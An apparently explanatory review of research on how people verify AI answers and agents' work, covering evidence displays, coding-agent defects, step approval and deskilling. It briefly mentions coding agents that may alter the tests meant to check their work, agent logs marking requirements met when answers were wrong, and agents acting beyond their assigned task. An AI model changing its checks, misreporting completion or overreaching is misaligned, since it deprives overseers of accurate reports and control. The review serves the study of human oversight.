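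Software can save people some of the searching by showing evidence beside each answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this. The study showed 162 people 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had the three most relevant paragraphs for each answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

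| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| False rejection rate (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

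The catch rates follow from the two rows above them. Right answers that people accept count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so subtracting acceptance from accuracy cancels them out. If 30% of answers are wrong and d is the catch rate, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2d − 1). For the AI explanations the difference is −0.057, so d is about 0.40.

People with AI explanations missed about 60% of the errors, more than twice the share missed by people with the full article. But they also rejected hardly any correct answers, which made up for most of the missed errors, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. By the formula used for Ana and Ben, sensitivity was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanations. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that the explanations mainly made people more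 willing to accept what they read.

Because of how the experiment was designed, the explanations may look worse than an honest second opinion would. The instructions told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes pointed out that a wrong answer was wrong. People who ask a chatbot to explain its own answer are in a similar position, except that nobody has told them the explanation is a check.

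The paragraphs were a good compromise for short factual answers. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over people with the paragraphs could be due to chance. It is also hard to tell from a few paragraphs what an answer has left out.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit in a system that answers questions from a food science database. Asked why spinach is good for gout, an early version found gout in the database but failed to look up spinach. The only sign of this was a missing row in a table, which the user had to notice. The improved version shows a summary of the evidence before the answer, because early users had tended to fixate on the answer. Six researchers who tried it used the evidence to trace some errors, but none could check information that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

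### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that AI explanations often disappoint because they improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider it much less important whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses a wall proves that the explanation is bad, but another route may still exist. If the AI says there is no way through, it has no route to draw for the person to check.

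Many explanations don't help readers check the AI's answer. An AI that judges whether a hotel review is fake may highlight the words that influenced it most, but a reader still can't tell from them whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld make an exception for factual questions where the AI quotes a passage from a trusted source, since the passage may be enough to answer the question.

Fok and Weld test the idea that explanations help when they let people verify the AI's answer. They use 29 results from earlier experiments, checking whether people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. People with explanations did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. They did not in 21 of the other 24 cases, and in the remaining three they did, but people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. The fit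 is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations into the two groups themselves, after the results were public. A stronger test would sort the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

The comparison by Irons and colleagues comes close to such a test. Its catch rates support the argument, but its sensitivity figures support it less clearly, because people given AI explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people given the retrieved paragraphs.

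### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the idea to score AI models on what they call error verifiability. A rater judges whether an answer is right, once with only the answer and once with the AI's justification. The researchers then sort the cases into four groups, calculate how often the rater is correct with the justification in each group, and take the unweighted average of the four rates.

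| AI's answer | Verdict without the justification | Correct verdicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 40% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 80% |
| Right | Rejected | 75% |
| Right | Accepted | 95% |

The score is (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.95) ÷ 4, or about 0.73. Since each group counts equally, a rater who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5 however accurate the AI is. Overall accuracy is a weaker measure of checking because the same rater would score higher whenever the AI was more accurate.

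Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems, to see how people use justifications. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. The working gave them no visible help, but the difference is small and could easily be chance with so few people, and these students could often solve the problems themselves.

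For larger comparisons, the researchers used AI models as raters. More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because the raters missed more of these models' wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive without their errors becoming easier to detect. Another possibility is that a strong model's errors are on harder questions, where any justification would be difficult to judge. Sorting cases by the rater's first verdict accounts for some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all.

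Rewriting the justifications in simpler or better-organised language did not reliably help. On factual questions, having a stronger AI check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The improvement came from new information about the claims, which fits Fok and Weld's argument.

### What citations do

A link could give the reader this kind of outside information, provided that the reader opens it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot always gave working links to its sources, yet these made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited. That figure is a share of the pages visited, not the share of links that people opened. People did nearly all their outside checking through their own searches, and a search button just below the chat offered an easy alternative to the links. A page the AI did not choose is more likely to contradict it, but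 relying on their own searches meant that people rarely found out whether the cited page supported the claim.

It is less clear whether the mere presence of links makes people more trusting, though the available evidence leans against it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle plausible but false AI answers, associate citations with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. However, Lee and colleagues describe a study in which even experts put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. An experimenter could separate the effect of a link's presence from the effect of its contents by showing people the same wrong answer with relevant links, irrelevant links or no links.

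Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on AI advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant. People use these to change a flight or understand a symptom, and may reasonably assume that the organisation stands behind the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. A customer would have needed a reason to doubt the chatbot before checking there.

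Researchers have paid little attention to how such doubt arises. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, nearly all from other settings. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only six dealt with checking. If people stop relying on a wrong answer, they may have looked it up, or they may have become warier of everything the AI says.

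General warnings are the easiest remedy for an organisation to adopt, but they have the weakest evidence behind them. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail look more promising. In another study, they helped people verify errors in three kinds of task. A buyer using the car-buying tool, for example, might be told that it often gives the cargo space with the seats up, and would then know which figure to look up.

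## Experiments on checking work done by AI agents

Checking a chatbot's answer about a car's cargo space means looking up one figure, but an AI agent asked to build a booking system writes hundreds of lines of code and makes many small choices along the way. A user who didn't watch the agent work has to infer those choices from the finished product or the agent's log. The work also tends to come with signs of success, such as a list of passed tests, which people can easily mistake for proof that everything is right.

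Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR (2026), which tests AI models, cautions that a model that completes half the tasks of a certain length cannot simply take over all the shorter ones, because some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR also expects that an agent needing help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time.

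### Code that passes its tests but is wrong

After their interviews with AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks, such as totalling members' charges or merging a timetable of classes. A coding agent wrote the program for each task, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Each program had to pass built-in checks before they could submit it. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

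The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. In the remaining two it failed visibly, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Nobody could hand in code that failed the checks, so the visible failures were hard to overlook. The silent defects were much harder to catch, and people fixed only 28 of 71.

The researchers measured perceived oversight by asking people to rate, on five-point scales, how confident they felt and how thoroughly they had checked. They measured behavioural oversight by recording how people looked for evidence, such as by reading the code, rereading the requirements or running examples. They counted oversight as effective if the person fixed the defect.

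There was plenty of behavioural oversight, as the table shows.

| What people did | Silent-defect tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Got evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. People recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence that exposed it. Most of those who failed had never created the conditions that would make the program go wrong.

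### A generic test and a targeted one

In the billing task, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. Here are the results three tests would give, using invented amounts.

| Test | Right total | The faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
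| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The first test is generic and shows only that the program runs and can read a charge. The second tests one of the task's rules, but not the broken one. Only the third exposes the fault. Writing the third test takes no special insight into the code, because a person can go through the requirements one at a time and ask what input would give a different answer if the program broke that rule.

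Writing down the expected $0 before running the test also helps. In five of the 71 tasks, people produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

Some participants had the agent write the tests. This saves time, but an agent that gets the refund rule wrong may write a test that expects $50, and the program will pass it. The person still has to check what each test expects and which rules have no test.

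Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed the timetable defect. The timetable program was supposed to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Running it on two back-to-back classes would have exposed this. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

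### Confidence, time and skill

People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. They rated their confidence in 43 of the missed cases, and chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. It may therefore be better to ask oneself "Did I check this as carefully as I normally do?" than "Am I sure?"

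People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairs, so the difference in checking time was smaller. But people who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), which suggests that they were reading or thinking.

The share of silent defects that people fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at delegating evidently does not teach people to find defects in the result.

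A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after one, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). If their alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen only to about 39%, the rate for people who met the silent defect before the visible failure. The 11 tasks came from just six people, so chance probably accounts for part of the drop, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

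The improvement between the two halves of the experiment is better supported. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half (more than 90% did so in both), but they recognised far more defects. Everyone had both feedback and practice, so it is unclear which helped.

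These programs were small enough to review in minutes, and four of the six were defective. Users have much less reason to suspect an agent that has worked well for months, and a defect is much harder to find in a day's worth of code. However, some participants said they would have checked more carefully if anything had been at stake.

### Reading the tests instead of the code

When there is too much code to read, people could read the shorter tests instead. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, examined whether people can judge tests reliably. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. The researchers showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right.

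The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the incorrect ones. The formula used for Ana and Ben gives them a sensitivity of about 0.6, half of Ana's. Their confidence was the same for both kinds of assertion, roughly 4 out of 5.

One function was meant to return the items two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but under the faulty assertion it would be [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw the faulty assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Anyone who had tried a list with a repeated number would have found the mistake in seconds.

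Ten other programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Plausible mistakes don't arouse suspicion, so people are unlikely to test them this way unless they make a habit of it.

Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than precise explanations did. People also spent longer on the faulty assertions they caught (123 seconds) than on those they accepted (97 seconds). Because nobody had to repair anything, this is clearer evidence that catching errors takes time than the coding experiment provides.

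The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results do not show how often current models make such mistakes. They do suggest that giving people something shorter to read is not enough if they still judge it by reading.

### Reading an agent's account of its work

Most delegated work outside programming has no tests to run. The closest evidence on checking such work is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

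In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent's log listed every step, with screenshots, and participants found it long and repetitive.

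The second study used shorter summaries. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is poor evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements, ticked off those the agent had met, and showed the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant part of the log. Participants judged four finished answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% with the log to 77% with the display.

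The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain came from two good answers that people wrongly rejected when using the ordinary log. People found errors somewhat faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The ticks may partly explain this, since the display ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met.

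With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. Both probably narrowed the difference between the displays.

### Approving each step

People can also check an agent while it works. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jobs with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

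Checking along the way can stop an early mistake from spoiling everything after it. Suppose a job has 30 steps of one minute each, a check takes two minutes, and whenever a check reveals an error the agent redoes everything since the last check. If each step goes wrong with probability p and the person checks after every n steps, the expected time in minutes is

**(30/n) × (n + 2) ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ.**

| When the person checks | 3% of steps go wrong | 0.3% of steps go wrong |
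|---|---|---|
| After every step | 93 minutes | 90 minutes |
| After every six steps | 48 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Only at the end | 80 minutes | 35 minutes |

Occasional checks are by far the fastest option with the less reliable agent, while checking only at the end is fastest with the better one. But the formula assumes that every check finds every error, which is least believable when someone checks a long job only once, after it is finished, and expects it to be right.

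*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed model of this kind to decide when an agent should pause for confirmation. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, the pauses cut the time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. In earlier interviews, most people had disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself." The main results cover time and preference, so they don't show whether the pauses made people better at noticing subtle errors.

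Approval also means little if people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. An agent may make hundreds of such requests in a session, and some users switch on a mode that approves everything.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. For a user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an AI model screened 18 actions by an agent. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. This nearly halves the requests without hiding any of the seven, but the user still has to identify and refuse them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate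 a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they could correct them.

Reviewing changes piece by piece may help people understand the result. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small web game, half with a coding agent and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent completed more of the game but did much worse on questions about their own code. Within the agent group, seven students had at some point approved changes file by file, and they averaged 78% on the questions. Six had let changes through by typing the next request, and they averaged 62%. The students who had approved changes file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand, so the habit may not be the cause of their higher scores. Their average was still below that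 of the chatbot group.

None of these experiments had people read, test and approve steps on the same work, so nobody can yet rank the three methods, but they seem to suit different problems. Pausing for approval is useful when the agent is about to make a choice that would be hard to reverse, such as which website to take prices from. A targeted test is better for checking a rule that the finished program must follow, because the person can compare the result with an expected one. Reading has the weakest record, with people missing about half of the errors in both the assertion and web-agent studies, but it may be the only way to discover that an agent has done something nobody asked for.

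### Leaving the review to other agents

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop having people inspect agents' code, because people reading changes on a screen are badly placed to find the errors and the queue for human review grows as agents write more. It claims that other agents can do the job at least as well and more cheaply. The experiments support the argument about human review better than the one about agents, since none of them compared the two.

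*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows a project with too much agent-written code to read in full. It explains why relying on unread agent code is only partly comparable to relying on compilers, which since the 1950s have translated programs into machine code that hardly anyone inspects. A compiler follows exact instructions, whereas a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means, and it may change the tests that are supposed to check its work.

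A second agent could well have caught the billing defect, because the requirements specified how to handle refunds. The aquarium question is harder to hand to a second agent. Daily ticket prices varied, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. A reviewing agent could have checked the arithmetic for any of these, but it would have had to ask which one the person wanted.

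## Studies of whether AI use weakens the skills that checking needs

The usual worry about delegating to AI is that the more people hand over a kind of work, the worse they get at doing it themselves, and therefore the fewer of the AI's errors they catch. Most studies test only whether the skill weakens, so they can't show that more errors get through as a result.

Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after relying on a tool, is also easy to confuse with other problems. A doctor who can no longer spot a growth unaided has lost a skill and needs practice. A beginner who uses AI from the start may never acquire a skill in the first place. Someone who has just had a lot of help with fractions may still be able to do them but not feel like it, and may only need a break.

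### Working alone straight after using AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fraction problems or reading questions for about ten minutes. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave people three more problems. Others worked without AI throughout. There was no reward for right answers or penalty for wrong ones, and people could skip any problem.

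| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, alone throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, alone throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by asking it for the answers. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 26% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of those with AI. The second experiment instead screened participants with a test they took beforehand without AI. The gap there was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and is the better estimate for fractions.

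Part of the gap comes from AI users giving up on more problems. If they had skipped no more often than the others in the second experiment, and had solved the extra problems at their usual rate, the gap would have been a little under 4 points. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in that experiment, though not in the other two. People who worked alone had also just practised on eleven similar problems, which AI users had mostly not done themselves. The result may therefore reflect the benefit of practice more than any harm from AI.

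How people used the AI was associated with how well they did later. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people who had the AI and didn't use it solved 89%, well above those who never had it. So the groups evidently differed in more than how they used the AI, although their scores on the test beforehand were similar.

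Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even an hour. It may be only a temporary drop in motivation, which would be a good reason not to call it deskilling. The effect would still matter, because people usually check AI output just after using AI, and someone who gives up more quickly will check less well at that moment, even if they recover fully by the next morning.

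*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in how people judge news. The study followed 67 people through sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new ones alone.

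The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people had it. On the new items that followed, unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. People therefore seem to have recovered at least partly between sessions, as they would if much of the decline came from tiredness or short-lived dependence.

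The decline was almost entirely on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. In the terms used for AI output, the catch rate fell while false rejections stayed about the same. At least straight after using the chatbot, people had become worse at telling fake items from real ones, not simply more trusting overall.

The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of this. The researchers had also removed in advance the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had good reason to rely on it.

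The study covered in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* shows that people can credit an AI with teaching them while the group as a whole gets no better. The article goes further than the paper supports when it reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined. The paper classes 18 people (27%) as "Progressive Learners" from their written comments, but reports the decline for the whole sample, not for those 18. The classes are also loose, since the paper uses the same remarks from participant P48 as an example of both a "Growing Skeptic" and a "Dependency Developer".

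### Learning something new with AI

Beginners need to learn enough to check this kind of work later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, on reading code and on finding faults in it.

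According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding faults, the ones closest to checking. A likely reason is that programmers without AI dealt with more faults. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for programmers with AI, and they met more errors that required understanding Trio to fix. Shen and Tamkin compared the types of question only as an exploratory analysis, so the evidence for the overall gap is stronger than the evidence for this difference between question types.

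They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
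| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or confirm their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The best score comes from only two people, and everyone chose their own way of working, so the ranking within each half of the table means little. The difference between the halves is more credible. People who asked about concepts did about as well as people without AI and needed only two and a half minutes more than those who delegated everything. People who had the AI do their checking scored lowest and took the longest. Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and made no notable difference to the score, so extra effort helps only if it includes some thinking.

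In a much larger experiment at a Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help in mathematics. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and students practised, then took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books. Others had "GPT Base", which worked much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

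| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Exam scores fell 17% with GPT Base, but because scores were low to begin with, that was only about 5 points out of 100. The programmers' gap was 17 points, a much larger difference despite the matching number. GPT Tutor prevented nearly all the harm but produced no measurable extra learning, even though students' practice scores more than doubled. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much students learned with either tool.

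The students also misjudged their own progress. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. So someone who relies on a feeling of progress to judge whether they can still check this kind of work may be badly mistaken.

Other experiments show that people can learn from AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The help consisted of prepared hints and worked solutions, so people could not give the problems to ChatGPT to solve.

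*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another experiment covered by the same review, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on their learning.

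These results are compatible if the effect of AI on learning depends on how people use it. People who asked for finished answers usually learned less, while people who asked for explanations learned as much as they would have alone, or more. In most of these experiments people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may arise because keener learners asked for more explanations. The main exception is the Turkish experiment, in which the researchers decided which classes got answers and which got hints. But GPT Tutor also made fewer mistakes than GPT Base, so the hints may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

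### Doctors and pilots with years of experience

Experienced workers already have the skill, so a decline in their unaided work is better evidence of deskilling in the strict sense. The best-known case is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, comparing the three months before their clinics introduced AI with the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. This study was the only direct evidence the review found that clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

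A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that a doctor with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. A change of habit seems more plausible, such as waiting for the AI's markings and looking less carefully when there are none.

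Some evidence supports that explanation. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled significantly less far across the bowel wall when the AI was on. Replying to their critics, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating. They also suggest that trials favourable to AI may have overstated its benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become used to AI and so performed worse than normal without it.

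A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed the same doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
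| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the increase among less experienced doctors while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five more often, and two about as often.

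This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors most at risk are those who switch between working with and without AI, as most people who use it do.

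The trial could also have missed a real decline. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, but improvement over time could have hidden a loss there too.

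Pilots have used automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Werfelman (2015) reports that the 16 pilots' instrument scanning and manual control held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

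Pilots also had trouble recognising that an instrument system had failed. That makes the study more relevant to AI than its subject suggests, because a person who checks AI output needs to notice failures more than they need manual skill. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on this and the other tasks that gave pilots trouble. The study doesn't establish whether mind-wandering weakened the skill or whether less able pilots paid less attention.

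*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manually flown approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Both studies compared pilots with one another at a single point in time, so neither measured how much skill any pilot had lost.

### From weaker skills to missed errors

The second step of the argument, that losing skills makes people worse at checking, seems obvious and has some support. In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did. But the two groups differed in many ways besides skill, and neither group had lost skills. None of the studies described here tested the whole argument, which would require assigning some people to months of heavy AI use and others to little or none, then counting how many AI errors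 each group caught.

Among the studies of learning, Shen and Tamkin's comes closest to measuring checking skill, because its quiz included finding faults in code. Among the studies that follow people over time, the news study comes closest, because telling fake news from real is itself a checking task. The colonoscopy studies measure checking less directly than they seem to. They record what doctors find with the AI off, while a doctor checking an AI works with it on and has to notice the growths it fails to mark. Either ability could decline while the other stayed the same.

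In the Turkish experiment, the students had little skill and evidently copied many of GPT Base's mistakes. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. By the estimates in the earlier version, GPT Base would raise practice scores by about 36 points on a problem it always got right, and lower them by about 9 points on one where its reasoning was always wrong.

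Lack of skill was probably not the only reason students missed GPT Base's mistakes. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students could have caught many of the arithmetic errors by redoing the sum. The mistakes had little clear effect on exam scores, so Bastani and colleagues think those scores fell because students had used GPT Base as a "crutch", not because it had taught them errors.

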